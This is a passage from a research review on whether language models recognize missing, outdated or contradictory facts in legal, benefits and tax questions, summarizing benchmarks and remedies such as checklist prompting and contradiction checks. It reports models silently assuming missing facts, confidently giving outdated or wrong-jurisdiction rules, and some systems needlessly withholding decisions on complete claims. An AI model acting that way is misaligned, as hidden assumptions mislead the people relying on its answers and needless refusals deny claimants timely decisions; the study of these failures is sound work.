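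The way the question writers dealt with ambiguity is a greater limitation for local rules. One draft question asked which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law, meaning how far a party must pay for indirect losses. The final version makes the question fair by specifying that the Privy Council, a London court that hears appeals from several countries, decided the case in 2020. Users often leave out such details, and an agent has to notice that they are missing.

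The benchmark therefore tests whether models recognize when they do not know a rule. By design, it excludes questions that leave out the jurisdiction or a necessary fact. It also barely tests knowledge of recent changes in the law. Although the writers favored up-to-date sources, fewer than 2 percent of the original questions concerned information first published in 2025.

Jackson and colleagues argue that what a model knows matters even when it can search. A model has to recognize the terms and abbreviations in a request to search for the right thing, and one that misjudges its knowledge may search needlessly or fail to search when it should. An agent that doesn't know Chicago has its own deposit ordinance might look up Illinois law, find a real statute and stop there.

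### Questions that have no answer as asked

*AbstentionBench* covers much of what AA-Omniscience leaves out. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) built it from 20 datasets and tested 20 models on it. Some of the questions have no known answer, and others rest on a false premise, depend on outdated information or omit details needed to answer them. A deposit question that doesn't name a city would belong to the last group.

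Kirichenko and colleagues found that larger models were not much better at abstaining on such questions. They also found that models trained for reasoning, which write out a long chain of steps before answering, abstained 24 percent less on average than the ordinary models they were built on. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, the subjects in which the models had received that training.

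The models' reasoning steps suggest one way this happens. A model would sometimes note in its reasoning that a necessary figure was missing, then assume a value and give a definite final answer. An agent asked about a deposit could similarly note that the deadline depends on the state, assume California because it is common, and report 21 days without mentioning the assumption. A carefully worded instruction increased abstention, but Kirichenko and colleagues did not think it solved the problem.

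Developers usually train models to reason using problems with checkable answers. On such problems, an attempt that ends in "the question doesn't give enough information" gets no reward, so models have an incentive to guess, as Kalai and colleagues describe. This explanation fits the result, but the comparison doesn't prove it.

The models in *AbstentionBench* date from 2025 or earlier, and later results make the 24 percent figure a poor guide to current models. GPT-6 Astra can reason at length, and at its highest effort setting it had a much lower hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience than its predecessor, so long reasoning is evidently compatible with willingness to abstain. But every AA-Omniscience question has an answer, so the improvement shows that a model can learn to decline when it lacks a fact. It may still fail to notice when the user has left out a fact needed to answer.

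### Asking models to rate themselves

A model that always answers can still be useful if its confidence shows which answers to check. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) tested whether other self-ratings do this better than confidence. The study gave 12 models 38 tasks in eight areas, including coding, mathematics and languages. After each response, the model rated seven things from 1 to 10, among them its confidence, its ability, the effort required and how pleasant the task was.

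Bhattacharyya and colleagues measured how well each of the seven ratings separated right answers from wrong ones, using the chance that a right answer has a better rating than a wrong one. A score of 50 percent is no better than guessing. Another rating usually did better than confidence. On the standard tasks, the best rating for each model beat confidence by an average of 10.1 percentage points for commercial models and 8.4 for open ones. On the hard tasks, the margins were 6.7 and 8.9 points.

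Effort and ability accounted for most of the improvement, and ratings such as pleasantness added little. Confidence ratings were too high in models of every size, while effort ratings were less optimistic and more stable. Picking the best of seven ratings after seeing the results makes that rating look somewhat better than it is. However, effort also added information when Bhattacharyya and colleagues combined it with confidence, which is harder to explain as luck.

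Effort ratings were most informative when a task required reasoning, and ability and confidence ratings when it mainly required recall. A deposit claim requires both, since the agent has to recall the time limit and then work out when it began to run. A high confidence rating may be some evidence that the agent has recalled the limit correctly, but a high effort rating may be a better warning that it has miscounted the days.

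Averaging all seven ratings did 7 to 12 points worse than using confidence alone, but a program that learned from past results how much weight to give each rating did 5 to 17 points better. Such a program needs solved cases to learn from, and the experiments by Kamath and colleagues suggest that it will work less well in a jurisdiction unlike those the cases came from.

### Signals inside models

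A self-rating is also text the model generates, and may not reflect how the model produced its answer. Researchers can also examine the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes as it processes a prompt. Some use a sparse autoencoder, a second program that breaks this activity into many simpler patterns called features. One feature might become active whenever the text concerns a city.

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) looked for features inside small open models from Google that relate to whether the model knows an entity. The researchers asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed an entity as known if the model recalled at least two facts about it correctly, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Across all four kinds of entity, some features were active mainly for known entities and others mainly for unknown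 ones.

They then changed the features directly to see whether the model's behavior depended on them. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made a chat model decline questions about entities it knew. Strengthening the "known" feature made it answer questions about entities it didn't know, using invented details. These features therefore help determine whether the model answers.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar mechanism in a larger commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The Anthropic researchers used circuit tracing, which maps how features strengthen or suppress one another as a model responds to a particular prompt. Features that lead the model to decline were active by default when a user asked a question, but a familiar name activated other features that suppressed them. The model therefore named Michael Jordan's sport but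 declined to guess the sport of Michael Batkin, an invented person.

The mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper that he did not write. They think the familiar name suppressed the model's tendency to decline, even though it could not recall any of his papers. Their method gave them a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

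Place names could mislead a model in the same way. Training data includes a great deal about Chicago, such as the city's architecture, politics and weather. If the city's name activates the same kind of feature, the model will be inclined to answer a question about deposits even if it never learned the ordinance. The name of a small Illinois town might leave the tendency to decline in place. The model would then be most likely to confabulate about well-known places with their own rules, where an answer also sounds most plausible.

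This goes beyond the findings, because neither study used statutes or ordinances. But the concern is reasonable given how Ferrando and colleagues define "known". A model that could recall two facts about a city would count as knowing it, even if neither fact concerned housing law. To be useful for procedural work, a signal would have to respond to the combination of place, subject and date.

*LatentRefusal* (2026) trains a detector for a more specific gap, questions that ask for something a database doesn't contain. A system that turns ordinary language into database queries may still respond to such a question with a query that runs and returns a misleading result. The detector is a small classifier that reads the model's hidden layers, the stages of computation between prompt and output, and predicts whether the database can answer the question. The system can then decline before it runs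 a query.

A housing agency could use the same approach to check a tenant's request against its records. Suppose the records include the end date of each lease but not the move-out date on which a California deadline depends. A classifier trained on similar cases might detect the gap because the prompt contains both the question and a description of the records. If the model never learned a rule, the prompt contains no such mismatch unless the agent has already retrieved the ordinance.

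Developers also need access to a model's internal activity to use any of these detectors. The companies behind many leading models don't provide it, which is one reason Bhattacharyya and colleagues relied on ratings in words. A company that builds a benefits agent on someone else's model may have only the model's answers and its stated confidence.

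## Experiments that change or leave out the jurisdiction

General tests can't show whether a model knows Chicago's rules as well as California's, because the questions differ in subject and difficulty. Researchers can isolate the effect of place by asking the same question about several places. They can also leave the place out and see which place's rules the model applies, or name the place and count how often the model declines to answer.

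### The same problem in three cities

Early work compared American courts. According to Curran and colleagues, *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl and colleagues, 2024) found that public chatbots often hallucinated legal facts and that models' knowledge of case law differed between federal circuits, most of which cover a region of the country. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) reports that hallucination is less common for more prominent cases. However, circuits decide different cases, so the questions changed along with the jurisdiction.

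Curran and colleagues asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same legal questions about Los Angeles, London and Sydney. They took 100 requests for legal advice from Reddit, 25 each on housing, employment, family matters, and crime and traffic. They cut each request to a short scenario and a question, and removed clues to its origin. Each model had to answer the question, cite a specific provision and summarize it. Two lawyers then looked up the provisions and checked the summaries.

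Errors appeared in 45 percent of the 300 responses for Los Angeles, 55 percent of the 300 for London and 61 percent of the 300 for Sydney. These figures include minor errors, such as citing the subsection next to the right one. The rates for serious errors alone were 24, 37 and 46 percent, so the rate for Sydney was almost twice the rate for Los Angeles. Only 0.5 percent of responses cited a law that didn't exist, so an agent that checked only whether a cited statute was real would miss nearly all of these errors.

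Housing had the highest error rate in all three cities, reaching 79 percent in Sydney. The models cited the New South Wales tenancy act 32 times and made at least a minor error every time. They cited the Fair Work Act, Australia's federal employment law, 33 times and made errors in 39 percent of cases. Curran and colleagues say this contrast supports their suggestion that models learn the laws of larger jurisdictions better. The difference in subject may explain part of the contrast, since the models did worst on housing in every city.

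One scoring choice favored Gemini. The models could say that no written law applied, and the lawyers did not count this as an error. Gemini said so in 75 of its 300 responses, GPT-4o in 10 and Claude in 1. Counting only the responses that cited a law raises Gemini's error rate from 53 to 71 percent and GPT-4o's from 52 to 54 percent, while Claude's stays at 56 percent.

All three models date from late 2024 and had no search tool, so their error rates are weak evidence of how accurate a current agent would be.

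### Another state's rule or an old one

A newer experiment also changes only the place. In *Right Number, Wrong State?*, Feng (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol about Medicaid, the American health insurance program for people with low incomes. The 153 questions covered three income limits in all 50 states and the District of Columbia, and Feng asked each one twice. The models had no search tool and did little or no reasoning before answering.

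Between 48 and 68 percent of responses gave the right limit for pregnant women and infants, but only 21 to 28 percent did for parents. These rates can't be compared with those for the three cities, because Feng required an exact number and Curran and colleagues graded a summary. Feng's results do show that fairly recent models still fail to state many local rules correctly from memory.

Feng also examined where the wrong numbers came from. GPT-5.6 Sol answered a question about New Mexico with New York's limit for infants, 405 percent of the federal poverty level. Such a match can be a coincidence, because many states share the same limits, or the figure can be out of date. Claude's figure for parents in Oklahoma, 41 percent, is Iowa's current limit, but it was also Oklahoma's limit in 2018.

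Feng therefore compared each wrong answer with the state's own records before comparing it with other states. These records included the state's limits since 2018 and the same limit under a different reporting convention. With these checks, Feng counted 25 questions on which GPT-5.6 Sol gave another state's value both times, and 10 for Claude. Without them, the counts would have been 47 and 37. Most of Claude's apparent confusions were the right state's own figures, so a developer using the simpler count would wrongly conclude that Claude often confused one state with another.

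Complete records of this kind are hard to assemble. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) describes a test on unemployment law in all 50 states, in which a specialized research system initially scored 83 percent. Its score rose to 92 percent after the researchers checked its apparent mistakes against the statutes and found that the government experts who compiled the answers had missed some provisions.

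A model can also know several rules but match them to the wrong jurisdictions. In *CrossLex*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026) wrote 385 sets of facts and asked how each would turn out under the law of China, California and Germany. In one example, a 16-year-old buys an online membership. California law may let the minor cancel the contract, while in China its validity may depend on the guardian's approval.

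Models often picked the right answer when choosing among complete combinations of three outcomes, but could do much worse when they had to match each outcome to its jurisdiction separately. Complete combinations may let a model rule out wrong options without being sure of every country's rule. Yang and colleagues kept only questions on which three models agreed about both the answer and its source, which probably removed many of the more obscure rules.

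### Repeated answers as a warning signal

An agent could treat differing answers to a repeated question as a warning, as Kalai and colleagues did with pairs of answers. Curran and colleagues ran every prompt ten times and had the lawyers grade the most common response. They also counted how many of the ten responses matched it word for word, from one (all different) to ten (all identical).

They then compared the error rates at these ten levels of agreement. The Spearman correlation between agreement and error rate was −0.89, where −1 would mean that the error rate fell with every step up in agreement. For serious errors, the correlation was −0.94. Answers that recurred were more often right, and a developer can check for recurrence without access to the model's internal activity.

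The correlation doesn't measure how reliable a recurring answer is. A steady fall in errors from 90 percent to 80 would give the same correlation as a steady fall from 90 percent to 10. For GPT-4o alone, the correlation was weaker, at −0.60, and was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

Feng's results show why agreement can mislead. In more than 40 percent of the cases where a model gave the same number twice, the number was wrong. When Claude answered the question about parents, its two answers matched for 42 of the 51 jurisdictions:

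- 10 were right.
- 9 were the right limit under a different reporting convention.
- 12 were outdated.
- 6 were nationwide figures rather than the state's own.
- 3 were another state's limit.
- 2 had no identifiable source.

The two answers differed for the other nine jurisdictions, and only 1 of those 18 answers was right. Disagreement was therefore a good reason to look up the rule, but the rule still needed looking up when the answers agreed.

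These results don't contradict the earlier correlation, because ten samples are a stricter check than two, and a model is more likely to repeat a single number than a paragraph with a citation. But more samples would not help much if the rule changed after the model had learned it well. A model that learned Louisiana's old one-month deadline might give it in all ten samples.

### Laws that changed after training

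Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, tested for outdated knowledge. They looked for provisions that had changed after November 1, 2024 in six German statutes, and used a language model to write questions whose answers depended on the change. Legal experts checked the questions and kept 115. In one, set in February 2025, a tenant objects by email to the end of a lease. Before January 1, 2025, the objection had to be in writing and signed, but since then an email has been enough.

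The two models, ChatGPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, had finished training before the changes. They answered from memory, with web search, or with statutes from a database that returned only the versions in force on the date in the question. Their instructions included a fixed sentence to use when they had too little information. Another model graded the answers, and its scores agreed well with a legal expert's on a sample of 192 answers. The table shows the share of answers that got full marks for the outcome and for using the right version of the law. The database rows are for the setup that searched by similarity of meaning.

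| Model | Source of the law | Right outcome | Right version | Declined, out of 115 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1 | Memory | 40% | 14% | 0 |
| ChatGPT-5.1 | Web search | 47% | 17% | 0 |
| ChatGPT-5.1 | Database filtered by date | 83% | 75% | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Memory | 24% | 5% | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Web search | 63% | 56% | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Database filtered by date | 87% | 70% | 0 |

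Even the 40 percent figure overstates ChatGPT-5.1's knowledge. Many questions had only two possible outcomes, so guessing would often succeed, and neither model received full marks for its legal reasoning on any question when it relied on memory. Prior and colleagues found that in most cases the models confidently applied the old law.

Web search helped ChatGPT-5.1 much less than it helped Claude. Each model chose whether to search, and the scores alone don't show whether ChatGPT-5.1 searched too rarely or found the wrong text. The database avoided both problems because it supplied the law every time and excluded versions from the wrong period.

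An agent can also make the opposite mistake and apply a new law to old events. Prior and colleagues wrote another 197 questions in which an earlier version of the law governed the case, and tested three other models on them. With web search, the models scored 0.20 to 0.24 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the events happened before late October 2014 than when they happened later. Searches may tend to return current law, which is usually what people want. But the newest text of the statute may be the wrong one for a Louisiana tenancy that ended before August 2026, so the agent would need to know when the tenancy ended to choose a version.

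In *Can LLMs Time Travel?*, Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in Chinese law. They asked models to recite articles of statutes as they stood in a given year, using 13 versions from 2000 to 2025. Accuracy was highest for versions from around 2021 and 2022, near the end of the models' training, and lower for older and newer ones.

Fan and colleagues also counted how often search agents put a date in their queries. Each of the two test sets had more than 500 questions that named a year, but existing agents included a date in only 97 to 227 queries. An agent they trained on questions from different periods included one in 502 queries on one set and 537 on the other. All of these agents used the same small model, so larger models may add dates more often without special training.

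### Questions that name no country

Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, left out the jurisdiction, which the questions in the experiments above had stated or made clear. They wrote 60 short prompts on matters such as tax filing, minimum wages and unemployment insurance, and gave them in English and Mandarin Chinese to seven models from American and Chinese developers. The models received either no extra instruction, an instruction to be helpful and concise, or one to give only one answer.

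This produced 2,520 responses. A bilingual annotator recorded whose rules each response used, without knowing which model had written it. A second person independently labeled 150 of the responses and agreed with the annotator on 83 percent of them. The table combines the results for all seven models but leaves out the "helpful" instruction. Under that instruction, about a quarter of English prompts still led to American rules, and 45 percent of Chinese prompts led to Chinese rules.

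| Language and instruction | US rules | Chinese rules | Another single jurisdiction | Several compared | General answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, no instruction | 23.6% | 3.6% | 1.2% | 46.2% | 25.5% |
| English, one answer only | 74.5% | 0.7% | 16.0% | 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Chinese, no instruction | 1.0% | 51.0% | 0.2% | 12.4% | 35.5% |
| Chinese, one answer only | 2.4% | 53.3% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 42.9% |

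The instruction to give one answer tripled the share of responses to English prompts that used American rules. It had little effect on the use of Chinese rules for Chinese prompts, because about half of those responses already used them. All seven models used Chinese rules more often when prompted in Chinese and American rules more often when prompted in English.

Language is a poor basis for choosing a rule, although it gives some evidence of where a user is. The Chinese prompts, for example, used simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China but not in Taiwan or Hong Kong. But a Chinese speaker renting in Chicago might receive an accurate account of tenancy law in China, and Wang and Suresh cite a report of accountants correcting AI advice that applied American tax rules to Canadians.

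The prompts were topics, such as "Unemployment insurance and its coverage", rather than requests for help, so a general answer or a comparison of countries is a sensible response. But an agent completing a claim form has to enter a single deadline. Responses to the instruction to give one answer may therefore be a better guide to what agents do when they don't ask the user.

The annotator also gave the same label to a response that began by saying it covered only the United States and to one that applied American rules without saying so. There was no separate label for asking the user which country they meant. The 74.5 percent figure therefore measures how often American rules shaped an answer, and the share of answers that would mislead a user is probably smaller. Wang and Suresh recommend that a system that doesn't know the location ask for it or state the scope of its answer.

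### Abstention on questions about British government services

In *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) measured how often models decline to answer questions when told where the user lives. They collected 2,781 pages from gov.uk, the British government's website, and used a language model to turn them into 22,066 questions with reference answers. The questions cover benefits, taxes, housing and other services, and each comes with an invented user's age, income and region.

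Majithia and colleagues tested eleven models on up to 7,355 of the questions. Without example answers in the prompt, the models abstained on 0 to 1.4 percent of them. With three examples, the highest rate was 1.6 percent. The program used to classify responses mislabeled about 0.7 percent of valid answers as abstentions. Most of the measured rates are so close to this error rate that they might include hardly any real abstentions.

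Low abstention would be no problem if the models knew the answers. To check this, a second program split each response and its reference answer into short factual claims, and judged which claims in the response the reference supported. The score is

precision = supported claims / claims in the response

recall = supported claims / facts in the reference, up to a maximum of 1

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

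Average scores without examples ranged from 0.75 for Kimi-K2-Instruct to 0.87 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Every model's median was higher than its average, so some answers scored far below the rest. These low-scoring answers are the benchmark's strongest evidence that models fail to recognize gaps, because the models almost never declined to answer, even on questions where they did badly.

The strength of that evidence depends on whether the low scores reflect real mistakes, and the reference answers are not always reliable. One published example tells an employer that a refund typically takes three weeks, "but it can take up to 10 days" if the employer provides bank details. Three people reviewed a sample of 100 questions and answers, but nobody checked all 22,066. Government rules also change, so the reference answers will become outdated.

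The judge was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model that was also one of the eleven under test. Majithia and colleagues found that its scores agreed well with human judgments, but the published averages suggest it was lenient. If each fact in a reference can support only one claim, a response with 17 more claims than the reference can score at most 0.54 when the reference contains 10 facts and 0.70 when it contains 20. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged about 17 extra claims and still scored 0.87, although the reference answers averaged only about 500 characters. The judge must often have matched several claims to the same fact or accepted claims that the reference did not contain.

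This also weakens recall as a measure of completeness. Recall counts supported claims, not the reference facts that the response covers, so a response can repeat the easy facts in different forms, leave out a required notice and still get a perfect recall score.

The design also discouraged abstention. Majithia and colleagues told the question writer to ask only about definite information on the page, and adjusted its instructions to keep reference answers from unnecessarily referring users to other authorities. The tested models received the user's region and an instruction to answer. The classifier counted advice to consult an expert as part of an answer, so a model could give a rule and suggest checking it with the local council without being marked as abstaining. The low abstention rates show that models seldom refuse ordinary questions about services, but not how they would respond if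 the region were missing or the page didn't contain the answer.

### Knowledge and recognition

Most of these experiments give far better evidence of what models know than of whether they recognize what they don't know. When Gemini's most common response was to decline, as happened in eight cases, Curran and colleagues graded its next most common response. Feng asked for a percentage in a fixed format, and all 612 responses could be scored. A wrong number would have received the same mark whether or not the model registered its own uncertainty.

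The German experiment let models decline to answer. Its instructions told them to rely only on the legal texts provided, but no texts were provided when they answered from memory. ChatGPT-5.1 still answered all 115 questions. Claude Sonnet 3.7 declined 22, but this doesn't establish that it recognized which laws were unfamiliar. It might have declined just as often on laws that had not changed, and the experiment had no matching questions about those.

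Taranukhin and Shwartz propose tests that specify the right response to each kind of gap. If the law has changed, for example, the model should apply the version in force on the date in question.

Such tests would reveal more if each question with a missing detail were paired with a version that includes it. A tester could give an agent the deposit request once with the city and once without it. An agent that recognizes when the city is missing would ask for it only in the second case, while a merely cautious agent would ask both times.

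## Experiments that remove or contradict facts in benefits and tax cases

*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) points out that people who handle a legal problem without a lawyer may leave out necessary facts because they don't know which ones matter. To test how models respond, researchers supply the law and remove or contradict a fact in a case that the model could otherwise decide.

### Unemployment claims with missing facts

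For *Learning When Not to Decide* (2026), Afane, Ouyang and colleagues wrote 250 questions about unemployment insurance in Colorado. They worked with the state's labor department and had access to the guides it uses to train adjudicators, the officials who decide claims. In 56 percent of the questions, they left out one to four facts an adjudicator would need, so the right answer was "inconclusive". The other 44 percent were complete.

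Some of these facts are easy to define. Under the Colorado statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, a worker who loses a job over non-prescribed drug use can receive full benefits only if they declare a substance use disorder to the state and support the claim with documents such as a written medical statement. A worker who isn't yet in treatment must also show registration in a program within four weeks of that statement. If a claim doesn't mention any such documents, an adjudicator can't decide it, because the worker may or may not have them.

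Every system received the same statutes, regulations and official guidance, so missing legal material is unlikely to explain a failure to defer. The table shows how often each system gave the right answer, first with an ordinary prompt and then with explicit instructions to defer when a critical fact was missing. NotebookLM is Google's tool for answering questions about uploaded documents.

| System | Complete cases, ordinary prompt | Incomplete cases, ordinary prompt | Complete cases, explicit instructions | Incomplete cases, explicit instructions |
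|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 8% | 90% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 | 90% | 15% | 88% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 30% | 68% | 90% |
| NotebookLM | 90% | 8% | – | – |

With the ordinary prompt, the four systems deferred correctly in 15 percent of the incomplete cases on average. They did better when more facts were missing. GPT-5.2 deferred in 70 percent of the cases that lacked four facts, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and NotebookLM deferred in 7 percent of those that lacked one. A claim with a single gap is probably more dangerous than one with several, because it looks much like a complete claim.

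The systems also erred in different directions. Claude ruled the claimant ineligible in 94 of the 139 incomplete cases, although none contained a disqualifying fact. A false denial costs the claimant income during unemployment, and a false approval creates a debt the state may later try to collect. Afane and colleagues cite Michigan's automated system, which falsely accused more than 20,000 people of fraud, as an example of deciding without enough evidence.

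The explicit instructions were to answer "Inconclusive" when critical information was missing, to list the missing facts and to check each requirement in the statute. With these instructions, GPT-5.2 correctly deferred far more often, but it also withheld decisions on claims it had enough information to decide. Claude avoided this problem and improved on complete cases, but it still decided more than half of the incomplete ones.

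Afane and colleagues next combined these instructions with five established prompting techniques, including step-by-step reasoning and a debate between several copies of the model. GPT-5.2 then decided more cases instead of deferring. Its accuracy on complete cases rose from 68 percent to between 76 and 87 percent, but it deferred in only 49 to 64 percent of the incomplete ones. Telling the model to look for gaps systematically as well reversed this trade-off. Correct deferrals rose to between 84 and 96 percent, but accuracy on complete cases fell to between 50 and 74 percent.

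### Listing the requirements before deciding

As a remedy, Afane and colleagues propose SPEC (Structured Prompting for Evidence Checklists), which separates the search for gaps from the decision. In one of their cases, an employer permanently cut a worker's hourly rate from $35 to $25, citing budget constraints, and the worker quit within a week. Similar jobs in the area pay $32 to $38. SPEC would handle this claim roughly as follows.

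1. **Collect the law.** The system copies the relevant passages word for word and draws no conclusions. Colorado grants full benefits to a worker who leaves over an unreasonable pay cut. The state must consider whether the cut applied to similar workers or only to this one, whether other workers agreed to it, the employer's finances and the state's economy. The guidance also requires that the claimant objected and did not accept the new terms.
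2. **List the requirements.** A first call to the model turns these passages into a checklist of required elements, factors to consider and principles from past cases. It doesn't assess the claim yet.
3. **Match the facts.** A second call marks each item as satisfied, with a quotation from the claim, or as unaddressed. The claim gives the size of the cut and the local pay range, and mentions the employer's budget. It contains nothing about other workers, or about whether the claimant objected before quitting. The model then judges which of these gaps could change the outcome.
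4. **Review the result.** A third call checks the earlier work and can overrule it. It might accept that someone who quits within a week has rejected the new rate. It can't infer whether colleagues took the same cut.
5. **Decide or defer.** If no critical gap remains, the system decides the claim. Otherwise it answers "inconclusive" and lists what is missing, so here an adjudicator would know to ask the employer about the other workers.

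The review has to separate the missing facts that matter to a claim from those that don't. A claimant is unlikely to describe the state's economy, so a system that treated every unmentioned factor as critical could rarely decide a claim about a pay cut.

SPEC scored 89 percent on both complete and incomplete cases. It ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which deferred in only 8 percent of incomplete cases with the ordinary prompt. The model could evidently find most of the gaps, but it seldom acted on them when it was simply asked to answer.

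Afane and colleagues also tested the system with parts of the method removed. It deferred correctly in 75 percent of incomplete cases when a single call did all three jobs, and in 70 percent when the review was not separate. Even the single-call version did much better than Claude with explicit instructions alone, which deferred correctly in 44 percent, so the checklist seems to account for much of the improvement. The separate calls account for the rest but require more computation.

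The method also needs a reliable account of which facts matter. Colorado's internal guides provide one, but the department doesn't publish them, and an agent working in an unfamiliar jurisdiction may have only the statute. Afane and colleagues made their questions incomplete by deleting facts, but they acknowledge that real claims can contain vague statements, conflicting accounts and disputes about which facts are relevant.

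### The trade-off between deciding and deferring

The benefit of a system that can defer depends on how many cases are incomplete. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) had eight Colorado adjudicators work through 200 past claims, with and without a tool that drafted follow-up questions. The adjudicators asked for more facts in 87 percent of claims either way. Afane and colleagues infer that SPEC's advantage over other methods would probably be larger in a real office than in their own test, where 56 percent of the questions were incomplete.

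As a test of this, the table shows overall accuracy recalculated for different shares of incomplete cases. The "several lines of reasoning" row shows results for GPT-5.2 with one of the five prompting techniques plus the instruction to look for gaps.

| System | Complete cases | Incomplete cases | Overall, 20% incomplete | Overall, 56% incomplete | Overall, 87% incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
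| GPT-5.2, ordinary prompt | 85% | 30% | 74% | 54% | 37% |
| GPT-5.2, explicit instructions | 68% | 90% | 72% | 80% | 87% |
| GPT-5.2, several lines of reasoning | 53% | 96% | 62% | 77% | 90% |
| SPEC | 89% | 89% | 89% | 89% | 89% |
| A program that always answers "inconclusive" | 0% | 100% | 20% | 56% | 87% |

SPEC's lead over the ordinary prompt grows from 35 points to 52, but its lead over GPT-5.2 with explicit instructions shrinks from 9 points to 2. A program that never decides anything scores 87 percent, about as well as SPEC, so overall accuracy is almost useless for choosing between systems. An office would need to see the two error rates separately and decide how much each kind of error matters. Unnecessary deferral is harmful too, because a round of questions to the claimant and the employer can take weeks.

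The 87 percent figure may also be too high for unemployment claims in general. All the claims in the trial involved a worker who had quit, and Magesh and colleagues note that some other claims, such as undisputed layoffs, need little or no investigation. Adjudicators may also ask questions to be thorough when the file already contains enough to decide.

### Tax cases with missing or contradictory facts

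In *Solving Versus Verifying*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) compared how models handle missing and contradictory facts, using 91 cases from SARA (the StAtutory Reasoning Assessment), a collection of invented American tax cases with known answers. They gave each model the relevant statute and told it to return the tax owed in dollars, or "null" if the facts did not determine it.

Sadowski and Chudziak altered a tax case in which Alice earned $39,212 in 2017, her husband Bob earned nothing, and they filed separately. Alice owed $6,621. One version said only that Alice "had income", so her tax could not be calculated. Another kept her income but added that the couple filed jointly, which contradicted the statement that they filed separately. GPT-5 mini returned "null" when the income was missing, but answered $6,621 again when the filing statuses conflicted.

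There were 78 cases with a missing number and 108 with a contradiction about marital status, filing status or dependents. Each figure in the table is an average over three runs. An answer counts as right if it is within 10 percent of the correct tax.

| Model | Right on original cases | Abstained when a fact was missing | Abstained when facts conflicted | Found the conflict when asked to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
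| GPT-5 mini | 96.7% | 64.5% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 93.4% | 27.4% | 14.8% | 75.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.6% | 92.3% | 4.6% | 79.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 89.4% | 67.5% | 0.0% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 29.7% | 59.8% | 7.4% | 68.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17.9% | 85.0% | 43.2% | 77.2% |

GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 may have had low accuracy partly because they answered with a single number, without first working through the arithmetic step by step. Claude also abstained on 16.5 percent of the original cases, so some of its abstentions on contradictory cases probably reflect general uncertainty. The comparison between missing and conflicting facts is clearer for the other four models.

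Accuracy on the original cases poorly predicted how often a model would abstain when a fact was missing. Qwen3.7-Plus was the second most accurate model but abstained least often. In up to 47 percent of the cases with a missing fact, it returned $0 instead. A program that receives $0 can't distinguish it from a real finding that the taxpayer owes nothing.

The four most accurate models abstained on at most 15 percent of the contradictions. In 63 to 76 percent of the contradictory cases, they returned the answer to the original case without flagging a problem. Sadowski and Chudziak suggest that a missing number stops the calculation, whereas a contradiction still gives the model a value for every step, so it may use one of the two statements and continue. They saw only the final answers, so they could not confirm this. They also removed only numbers and contradicted only categories, so the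 kind of fact might explain part of the difference.

### A separate check for contradictions

Sadowski and Chudziak then gave each model the same cases but asked it to label the facts as sound, missing something or contradictory instead of calculating an answer. The four most accurate models flagged 75 to 83 percent of the contradictions that they had mostly ignored before. GPT-5 mini, for example, flagged the contradiction in a case where Alice and Bob had filed both jointly and separately.

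This suggests a simple remedy called a contradiction gate. The system prompts the model for an answer and separately has it check the facts for contradictions. If the check finds one, the system discards the answer and abstains. Across the six models, abstention on contradictory cases rose to between 70 and 83 percent. The gate requires one extra call to the model. It also lowered accuracy on the original cases by up to 5.1 percentage points, because the check sometimes reports a contradiction that isn't there, though three of the models lost no accuracy.

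Whether the check is worth the right answers it loses depends on how common contradictions are. GPT-5 mini lost the most, about 5 right answers, or 5 points, in 100 sound cases. Suppose that a wrong answer loses 9 points, as in the deposit example, and that half of the model's answers to contradictory cases happen to be right because it picked the true statement. Those answers are then worth −4 points each on average. In 100 contradictory cases, the check blocks about 76 of them and saves about 304 points. It is therefore worthwhile if there is more than about one contradictory case for every 60 sound ones, even without counting the few wrong answers it also blocks in sound cases.

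Repeating the question and comparing the answers would have worked much less well. For the four most accurate models, disagreement among a model's three runs revealed only 11 to 35 percent of the contradictions. Most of the models ran on a setting that makes repeated answers very similar, so more varied answers might have revealed more. Still, a model that ignores a contradiction once is likely to ignore it again, much as the models in the Medicaid experiment repeated outdated limits.

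With the check, the four most accurate models flagged 95 to 97 percent of conflicts about filing status, but only 30 to 59 percent of those about dependents. Some of the apparent misses may have been correct readings of the law, because a taxpayer can have a child and no dependents. A child counts as a dependent only if the child meets tests such as those for age and support.

### When a fact counts as missing

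The check was far less useful for missing facts. It labeled 95 to 100 percent of the cases with a deleted number as incomplete, but it also labeled 80 percent of the original cases that way. A system that abstained on every case labeled incomplete would have refused most of the cases it could solve, so the gate acts only on contradictions.

It was reasonable for the models to label the original cases incomplete, because SARA's short descriptions often omit details that could affect a real tax bill, such as the taxpayer's age, blindness or itemized deductions. The expected answers assume that nothing unusual applies. The models usually made the same assumption when calculating the tax, but they read the cases more strictly when judging whether the facts were sufficient.

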